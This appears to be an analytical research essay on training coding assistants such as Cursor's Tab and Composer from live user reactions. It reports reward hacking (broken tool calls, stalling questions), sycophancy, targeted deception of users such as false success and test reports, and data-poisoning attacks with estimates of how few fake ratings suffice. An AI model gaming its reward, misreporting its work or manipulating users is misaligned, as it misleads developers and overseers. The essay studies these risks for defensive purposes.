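If broken calls are discarded, making one is better than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. This fits Cursor's account that the model made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. A real attempt is then better at any chance of success above zero, as the last column shows.

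Composer didn't need a plan to learn the trick that Jackson and colleagues say it "figured out". Any model sometimes produces an invalid call by accident. On hard tasks, training makes real attempts less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the broken calls that training ignores become more likely. If the model breaks its call in 5% of hard sessions, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of doing so is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.029. This push is small, but it recurs with every update. After the repair, the gradient is −0.019, so broken calls become less likely.

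Subtracting a baseline from the rewards can make the flaw worse. If the average reward over all tasks is 0.2, the real attempt at the hard task counts as −0.8, while a discarded example still counts as 0. Discarding an example therefore has the same effect as giving it the average reward, so the broken call scores better than a real attempt on any task with less than a 60% chance of success.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in a model trained on mathematics. The training software cut off any answer that reached a length limit and counted it as wrong because it had no final result. Penalizing answers that might have been right seemed unfair, so the team tried leaving the cut-off answers out of training. The model became more accurate on the answers it finished, but it finished fewer and fewer of them, and its overall accuracy fell. The team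 considered this a form of reward hacking.

A chart of accuracy on the retained examples would hide a decline in the share of problems solved. If a model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, it solves 30% of the problems. If it later finishes only 40% and gets 60% of those right, the accuracy on the chart rises from 50% to 60%, but the model solves only 24% of the problems.

When the Skywork team counted cut-off answers as failures, the model learned to write shorter answers. It was as accurate as models trained with the other rules when tested with a much higher length limit, so the team kept counting cut-off answers as failures. But in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which concerns coding models, selectively discarding some cut-off answers gave better final results than discarding all or none, although discarding more of them made outputs grow faster towards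 the limit.

Invalid calls can also become more common when the software keeps them in the data but doesn't penalize them. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) at first answered each malformed call with an error message and let the agent continue. After about 40 training steps, small models often produced so many malformed calls that training crashed. The paper's fix, much like Cursor's, was to end each attempt at its first malformed call and treat it as a format violation.

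### Questions instead of edits

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward comes from its edits and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. With the same rewards as before and no penalty for asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of making a good edit is below 50%. If asking carries a penalty of 0.4, it should ask only when that chance is below 30%, because only then is the expected reward of editing below −0.4.

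Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask "never reverses". They say the editing rate falls precipitously if this isn't corrected. Under the simple scheme above, the incentive does reverse, because editing earns more on average when the chance of success is over 50%. Cursor has not explained the quirk, but a reward of −1 for a bad edit and 0 for a good one would keep the incentive from reversing, since no edit could then earn more than a question.

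Tab can also get a reward of 0 by showing nothing, but Cursor intended that. A developer who is typing usually loses little when Tab shows no suggestion, whereas a needless question from an agent only delays someone who has asked for a change.

Giving every question the same penalty would be crude, because some questions are worth asking, but this matters less if the reward also covers the edit that follows. Suppose a good edit gets a reward of 1, a bad edit gets −1, and each question has a penalty of 0.4. If the model has a 40% chance of making a good edit now, its expected reward for editing is −0.2. If the user's answer would raise that chance to 90%, the expected reward for asking is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the model should ask. If the request is already clear and the answer would raise the chance only to 45%, the expected reward for asking is −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5, so the model should edit.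 Cursor says only that it modified the reward function to stabilize the behaviour.

Cursor noticed the problem when it was monitoring how often Composer made edits and saw the rate fall. Jackson and colleagues don't attribute the discovery to user complaints, and they don't say how many checkpoints Cursor had released before it acted.

### Do live users expose reward hacks?

Cursor argues that reward hacks are harder to get away with in live training. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report.

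Some kinds of cheating are possible only because a task is artificial. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working project, and the model had to rebuild it. Cursor describes one case in which the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. A developer who asks for a new feature usually has no hidden copy of the answer for the model to find. She will also notice quickly if the model keeps asking questions instead of editing.

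But Cursor used automated monitoring tools to find the cheating in simulation, so simulated training is less vulnerable to cheating than the argument implies. In live training, a user's objection changes the model only if it affects the reward. When Composer made a broken tool call, the user may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded the example.

Users can also respond well to a model that is hacking its reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's general-purpose chatbot. Users could add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and about one message in a thousand received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train two new versions of the chatbot. They ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.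 The helpfulness figures in the table come from a separate automatic score.

| Version | Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the aggressive version learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 percentage points of the 28% rise. More of it probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. Still, this version scored best with real users, and the researchers found the early goodbyes by reading its messages.

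OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for its GPT-4o model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too eager to please. A small A/B test suggested that users liked it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The problem was clear two days after OpenAI finished releasing the model to everyone, and the company soon began to restore the old version. This supports Cursor's claim to some extent, because wide use exposed within days what the tests had missed. But the positive reactions in the A/B test had also helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. An online loop that updates every five hours could produce nine more checkpoints in the two days it took for the problem to become clear.

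Other faults take months to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. These increases persisted, and the study found that they slowed later work. The projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, when its agent ran on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so this isn't evidence about Composer's training. It does show that the first hour can reveal little about how code will affect later work. If a team notices the slowdown after two months, a training loop that produces a checkpoint every five hours could already have rewarded the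 code that caused it and produced almost 300 more checkpoints.

Some dissatisfied users leave without complaining. If 80 of an agent's 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 20 switch to another product, the satisfaction rate rises from 80% to 89%, although the agent hasn't improved. A company could catch this by tracking how many people leave, but it's hard to attribute a departure to a particular output.

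The user may also have no reason to complain because the code harms someone else. An agent might fix her slow export by sending thousands of requests to a free public service. Her export now works, so she keeps the code and thanks the agent, while the people who run the service pay for the traffic. A security flaw like the one in the XML example may harm her customers, and she may never learn the cause.

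Jackson and colleagues argue that raising the reward leads to a better model "by definition" if the reward "truly captures what users want." But reward hacking happens when the reward differs from what users want, so this condition excludes the problem by assumption. Live users make a hack easier to detect only if they notice it soon and react in a way the company records. For other hacks, Cursor needs the same kinds of monitoring and testing in live training as in simulation.

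### Can users plant behaviour in a shared model?

Because everyone's reactions train the same weights, someone could react dishonestly to change what other people see. Researchers call this data poisoning. A software company might want the assistant to recommend its library, or a criminal might want it to write code with a particular weakness.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simulated attacker could do this to a chat model using only prompts and up or down ratings of the answers. The researchers mixed 200 of the attacker's ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train small open models with about 7 billion weights. They then asked the models ordinary questions on the same subjects. The table shows how often the main model gave the planted answer.

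| What the attacker planted | Two-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little effect |
| An insecure way to connect to a website | 53% | 60% |

The insecure-code result is the most worrying and the most relevant to coding assistants. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to write is easier than teaching it a new fact. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the model repeated a planted claim in only 16% of its open answers. The attacks hardly changed scores on a short test of general knowledge, so a company that checked only such scores would have missed the attacks.

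It is unclear how many false ratings an attack needs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an early attack on training from human feedback required a possibly impractical amount of poisoned data. The attacker's 10% share in the main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment would also be very large for a popular product. But in another test on the false news, the researchers added 10,000 ordinary ratings to 100 false ones, and the model still chose the planted answer 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share. That test used two-choice questions, and the model already chose the false answer a third of the time before the attack. When the researchers planted the invented animal with a different training method, they reported only 11% on two-choice questions.

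### From ratings to accepted code

Few people rate chat answers, so a few hundred false ratings can be a noticeable share of the total. Tab may receive millions of reactions in each cycle, so the same number of false acceptances would probably be a much smaller share. A chat user can also ask for almost any text and then rate it, whereas a completion user can accept only what the model proposes and has less influence over what that is. Composer is an agent whose users write requests in words, so it is closer than Tab to the setting that Hillel and colleagues tested.

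*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) deals with attacks on a fixed set of preferences, where the attacker can't react to the model as it learns. In an online loop, the attacker can use the new model within hours and adjust the attack. But honest users are using it too, and if they reject the planted code, later updates will undo the damage. This works for suggestions that are plainly bad, but much less well for insecure code that runs correctly.

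A large overall volume of reactions may not protect against an attacker who cares about only one rare situation. Suppose honest developers accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time, and the company's threshold for showing it is 25%. If the model learned about this situation only from reactions to it, the number of false acceptances needed to reach the threshold would depend on the number of honest reactions in that situation.

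| Honest reactions | Honest acceptances | False acceptances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 100 | 20 | 7 |

Reactions to similar code also affect the model, so the real numbers could be higher or lower, but a little-used library has less protection than a popular one. In its accounts of Tab and Composer, Cursor doesn't mention any such attack or describe specific defences against one.

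People can distort the reward without meaning any harm. If a company sets its employees a target for AI use, some may accept every suggestion and then delete what they don't want, which inflates any reward based on acceptance.

### Fake accounts and coordinated groups

Attackers have targeted other systems that learn from users. Elie Bursztein, who then worked on Google's anti-abuse defences, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers had a financial motive, and the more people rely on coding assistants, the more an attacker could gain by influencing one.

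Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a fixed test set that includes known attacks. He also warns against letting feedback trigger penalties directly, and advises companies to first check that it is authentic and combine it with other evidence. His warning concerns systems that penalize content or accounts, but an online training loop turns feedback into changes to the model just as directly. The loop's evaluation step gives some protection if it tests for the behaviour an attacker has planted, but a general coding test may contain no task that uses the library the attacker chose.

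A limit on each account's influence works only if accounts are hard to create. Even with a limit of one reaction per account in each batch, the attack on the rare situation above would need only seven accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on websites that rank chatbots by users' votes, proposes a similar limit, such as the number of queries a typical user makes. It also proposes looking for users with unusual voting patterns, such as those who keep choosing the same model.

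*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested this kind of detection on data from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users rate notes that add context to posts. The test used real records from 172,780 active raters, but with the ratings of 1,000 of them altered. A third of those 1,000 voted along ideological lines, a third voted at random and a third always voted "helpful". The paper's method for estimating each rater's reliability had a 96% chance of ranking a randomly chosen honest rater above a randomly chosen altered one.

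That is a strong result, but these raters misbehaved all the time and didn't coordinate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates coordinated raters who try to suppress helpful notes on one side of an issue and otherwise rate like honest users. Their mostly good record makes them harder to identify from their overall behaviour. A group attacking a coding assistant could likewise use it normally except when a particular library appears.

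Recommendation systems face the same difficulty with fake profiles. *IndirectAD* (2025) reviews methods that look for suspicious sequences of actions or suspicious connections between users and items, and methods that make the model less sensitive to manipulated data. It leaves open whether making the model less sensitive would stop attacks that use only a small proportion of fake profiles.

Another approach is to calculate the most damage an attacker could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) does this for attackers who adapt while the model is learning, and tests the resulting guarantees on ratings of how helpful answers were. The model in that test computes a weighted sum of text features, so it is far simpler than Tab or Composer.

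Dishonest feedback would also be harder to detect for a coding assistant than for Community Notes. Many people rate the same note, so their ratings are easy to compare, but two developers rarely see the same suggestion in the same code. To tell whether an acceptance was suspicious, the company would have to estimate how honest developers would have reacted to the same suggestion, and for a rare library it would have few honest reactions to use.

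## Can training on acceptance teach a model to steer its user?

A model trained on user reactions may learn to change what its users write, believe or do next, if that earns better reactions. This can happen without an attacker sending false ratings to change the model, and without any plan on the model's part. It only requires that suggestions that influence the developer earn more reward than suggestions that don't.

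### Predicting an edit and getting one accepted

Jain describes Tab as trying to predict what the developer will do next, but its reward depends on whether she accepts the suggestion. The same suggestion usually serves both goals, but they conflict when she would accept code that she wouldn't have written. In the invented example below, A is the edit she would most likely have typed, and D is one she would never have typed. The last row uses the simplified reward with its 25% threshold.

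| | Suggestion A | Suggestion D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she would have typed it | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that she accepts it | 55% | 70% |
| Expected reward for acceptance | 0.30 | 0.45 |

A model trained to predict her edits shows A, while a model trained on acceptance shows D.

Whether D helps her depends on why she accepts it. Suppose she is about to write her own code to count the days between two dates. D might call a library function she didn't know about, which also handles leap years. She reads it, sees it is better than her plan, and uses the function again next time. Or D might wrap her calculation in code that ignores any error. The warning on her screen disappears, so she accepts, and months later the program produces wrong totals without any message. If both versions of D have a 70% chance of acceptance, they earn the same reward.

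Training the model to predict what the developer would type would avoid the ignored error, but it would also rule out the library function, because she wasn't going to type either. A model that offers only what developers were about to write can save them keystrokes but can't suggest better code.

One reasonable test is whether she would still accept D if she understood what it does and what it will lead to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a more formal test in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They treat a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state that can change, and the person may rate the same behaviour differently in different states. A system's behaviour is "unambiguously desirable" if, in every state the person could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing.

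The library function probably passes this test, since the developer prefers it to no suggestion both before and after she learns how it works. The ignored error fails because she would reject it once she saw the wrong totals. But the test can be too strict. If a suggestion moves her project to a framework she dislikes now but would prefer after six months of use, it fails because of her current dislike, even if the framework is a good choice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in some situations only doing nothing passes.

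### Credit for what happens next

D earns more than A from a single reaction. A model could also learn to make a suggestion with a lower chance of acceptance now because it leads to more acceptances later, but only if training gives the suggestion credit for those later acceptances. With a one-step reward, the software scores each suggestion by the reaction to that suggestion alone. With a session reward, it uses the sum

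G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the current suggestion, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 called the discount factor. Setting γ to 0 gives the one-step reward, and setting it to 1 counts later rewards in full.

Suppose a developer needs the same check in four parts of a program. The model can suggest one shared function, which she accepts 50% of the time, or pasted copies of the check, which she accepts 40% of the time. If she accepts the copies, she has to repeat every later change in each one, and the model can easily suggest these repeats. The model makes three more suggestions in the session, and she accepts 80% of them if the program contains the copies and 50% otherwise.

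| | Shared function | Pasted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this suggestion | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Reward for the next three | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Session reward with γ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

The one-step reward favours the shared function, while the session reward favours the copies, even though the copies create much of the work that the later suggestions save.

Tab's unpublished reward takes account of further suggestions after a jump, so it may be partly a session reward. The model has little opportunity to learn a strategy like the pasted copies if a jump gets credit only for the edit at its destination, but much more if credit extends over an hour of work.

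An agent can influence its own score within a single request. The developer reacts after reading the agent's summary, and the reward for the whole attempt depends partly on her reaction. A summary that makes mediocre work sound thorough could therefore raise the reward, even if the agent gets no credit for what happens in later sessions.

### Does planning ahead help a completion model?

A session reward can teach steering only if the model learns to use it, and there is some evidence that planning ahead helps little in autocomplete. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) studied completing ordinary sentences from text messages and Reddit. A small language model proposed words, and a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, decided whether to show one or wait for the user to type another letter.

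The reward measured the time a suggestion saved, with the time to write one character as the unit. For a suggestion of L characters, it was

- (1 − α)L − β if the user accepted it
- −αL − β if the user ignored it
- 0 if the model waited.

Here α is the penalty for reading one character and β is a fixed penalty for looking at any suggestion. The simulated users chose a sentence in advance, typed it without mistakes, and accepted a suggestion exactly when it matched the next part of that sentence.

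Planning can lead a model to wait for more information before guessing, as the researchers show in their analysis of two equally likely words. Suppose the user has typed "th" and wants either "this" or "they". A guess now is right half the time, while the next letter will show which word the user wants. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.115, guessing now earns 0.085 on average and waiting earns 0, so a one-step model guesses. Once later rewards count, guessing earns about 0.33 in total and waiting earns about 0.49, so a model that plans ahead waits.

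The advantage was small and depended on the assumed costs. Even with α between 0.3 and 0.4, where planning mattered most, models that planned ahead and models that didn't disagreed in only about 2% of situations in a test with 500 words. At the researchers' original estimate of α, about 0.08, the best model trained by reinforcement learning scored 9.37, compared with 9.27 for a simple rule that showed any word above a fixed probability, a difference within the margin of error. After a million training steps with α = 0.4, a model trained with PPO scored 3.14 if it planned ahead and 2.65 if it didn't. But PPO did worse than the simple rule, perhaps because the model didn't receive the language model's probabilities.

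Chitnis and colleagues then measured how much suggestions delayed nine people, who each typed 42 sentences with and without them. A correct suggestion delayed the next key press by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, regardless of the suggestion's length. These delays were so short that the fastest rule was to show the top word every time, which requires no planning. The researchers point out that real users dislike constant suggestions, so typing speed can't be all that matters to them.

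These simulations couldn't have produced steering, because each user's sentence was fixed before the first suggestion. Planning could improve the timing of suggestions but couldn't change what anyone wanted to write. A developer often hasn't decided on her next ten lines, so a suggestion could influence them far more.

### Three premises about influence

The theoretical argument that training can teach steering applies to any system that learns from people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender that learns to predict clicks. It can become more accurate by learning what its readers like, but also by changing their interests or driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. The system has an incentive to make such a change if doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if training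 wouldn't teach the system to act on it even with unlimited data, and revealed if training would. Three premises together imply a revealed incentive to influence users.

**The user's state affects the reward.** This premise holds in coding loops, where the state includes the code on the screen and the developer's habits, knowledge and trust in the assistant. For example, a developer's past accept rate was among the best predictors of acceptance in the industrial data described earlier.

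**The model's outputs affect that state.** Every accepted suggestion changes the file. Suggestions may also change the developer. After a month of good ones, she might read new ones less carefully and accept more of them. Chitnis and colleagues looked for the opposite effect, fatigue, and found no sign that people accepted fewer suggestions after seeing many. But their study of nine people typing 42 sentences reveals little about months of use. Outputs can also change who the users are, since dissatisfied ones may leave.

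**Training credits the effect.** Coding loops may not meet this premise. A one-step reward gives a suggestion no credit for making the developer more trusting tomorrow. A session reward credits such a change only if it increases reward within the session. Composer's reward can credit an effect on the developer's reaction to the current attempt, but Cursor hasn't published enough to show whether it also credits later effects.

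Carroll and colleagues illustrate the third premise with a hypothetical user, Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it changes him so that he rates each later one at 100. A system that adds up three or more ratings will show him the videos, though one that counts only the first rating won't. The researchers also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the best long-run average reward is higher after it than without it.

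This seems to favour one-step rewards, but a short horizon can also hide later harm from influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, so a one-step system chooses it and a system that plans ahead might not. Code that ignores an error is similar, because the warning disappears at once and the wrong totals come later. One-step rewards rule out strategies that depend on later gains, but they don't stop a model from learning whatever gets the current suggestion accepted.

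### Can repeated updates favour influence anyway?

Online training repeatedly updates a model on the same people's reactions, and each checkpoint serves users whom earlier checkpoints have already influenced. One might object that this repetition gives the training loop a long horizon even if each reward covers a single suggestion.

Krueger and colleagues tested the idea with a simple game. At each step, the learner can invest, which lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. Always investing averages 0 points a step, compared with −0.5 for never investing. But a learner trained only on its immediate reward shouldn't invest, because its training ignores the next step's reward.

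An ordinary policy gradient with a one-step reward behaved as intended and almost never learned to invest. The extra point arrives at the next step and is credited to whatever action the learner takes then. Likewise, in a coding loop, if earlier suggestions have made a developer more trusting, later suggestions of all kinds can be accepted more often, so the update doesn't particularly favour the kind that built the trust. Repeated updates alone therefore don't reveal the incentive.

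The result changed when the researchers used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had invested received extra points from their own earlier investments, so they scored higher and the method copied them. Large populations often ended up investing, even when the method compared learners after every step.

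Some one-step methods can fail even without selection. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, invested 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly compared investing after an investment, which earns 0, with not investing after no investment, which earns −0.5. It therefore credited the current investment with the benefit of the earlier one. A reward model trained on old logs could make a similar error if developers who often see one kind of suggestion have also grown used to it.

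In coding products, the closest equivalent of selection between learners is an A/B test. If each developer uses one version for several weeks, a version that makes her more likely to accept edits gets a higher accept rate. A company that keeps the version with the higher accept rate might therefore select for influence over developers, even if every gradient update used one-step rewards. This applies to both GitHub's releases and Cursor's checkpoints. The selection is probably weak when a company compares only a few versions, because small populations of learners in the game invested less than large ones.

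Krueger and colleagues propose moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This mostly worked in the game, although ten learners compared after every step still invested up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had shifted readers' interests faster and further than ordinary training had.

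A company could do something similar by moving developers to a different version every day. But this would also hide slow damage. If one version's code makes a project harder to work on two months later, developers who change versions daily will react equally badly to all versions, and the test won't show which version caused the problem.

### Evidence from chat models

Experiments on chat models provide more direct evidence than these games. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models in four kinds of conversation. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest version and used them to train the next, as in an online loop.

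| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

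The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the model didn't need a long horizon to learn these tactics. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

In another experiment with the therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Public tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original, because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

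The countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the therapy-style conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at flagging this as harmful.

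The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the setup for risky choices unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users do.

There is evidence from real users too, although it concerns milder behaviour. OpenAI believes that the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, including the user ratings described earlier, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept the model from being too eager to please. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked this problem. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't show that the model changed its users in order to get better ratings later.

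OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reveal harms that appear only after weeks, as with clickbait. But if the company trains on long-term satisfaction directly, the model is also rewarded for slower forms of influence, as in Bob's case.

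In Meta's chatbot experiment, a reward for single messages changed how conversations developed. The two versions trained on Love reactions said goodbye too often and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A user who gets no question has less reason to continue, so the model was influencing what people did next. Composer's reward instead made it ask too many questions, so whether a model asks too few or too many depends on what its reward leaves out.

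Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they seemed to predict whether people would keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But these users hadn't yet used a model trained to collect hearts, and the correlation might not hold for a chatbot that earns hearts by ending conversations.

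### How far does this carry over to code?

The largest increases in Love reactions came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A developer fixing an export has less use for warmth, and if an agent wrongly claims that the export works, she may find out within minutes by running the code. A person who gets bad relationship advice may never know what better advice would have done.

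How well the protection works depends on the kind of steering and on when its effects appear. The table lists some possibilities, with rough guesses at the timings. No company has reported that its training loop taught a model either of the last two kinds.

| What a model might learn | What would reveal it | When |
|---|---|---|
| To report tests as passing when they failed | Running the tests | Minutes |
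| To hide errors instead of fixing them | Wrong results in use | Days to months |
| To paste copies where a shared function would be better | Slower work on later changes | Weeks to months |
| To favour designs that only the assistant can easily maintain | Working without the assistant | Possibly never |

Only the false test report would normally come to light before Composer's next update, unless the company tests for the other effects separately.

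People also don't always check code as thoroughly as they could. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on both coding and factual questions. Of these results, this is the closest to a coding assistant, but the evaluators weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had to deal with the mistakes.

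The experiment with 2% of users suggests why an average could miss the problem. Suppose 2% of developers never run their tests, and a false report of success raises the chance that they react well from 60% to 90%. Among everyone else, it lowers that chance from 60% to 20%. A model that can't tell the groups apart gets far fewer good reactions overall if it makes false reports, so training discourages them. But if the model can recognise the first group, for instance because their projects show no recent test runs, it can make false reports only to them. The overall rate of good reactions then rises by 0.6 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement.

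The studies by Krueger, Carroll, Williams, Han, Chitnis and their colleagues give good reasons to think that training a coding assistant on developers' reactions could teach it to steer them, but they don't show that Tab, Composer or any other coding assistant manipulates its users. The study by Chitnis and colleagues used sentences that suggestions couldn't change, and the others didn't train a coding assistant on developers' reactions.

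A company with an online loop could test this directly by randomly assigning developers to one of two versions of the model for a month, then having everyone start a new project with the same version. If the first month had changed the developers, the two groups would still write or accept different code. That difference might be useful learning, such as knowing a better library function, so reviewers would need to judge the code without knowing which version each developer had used.
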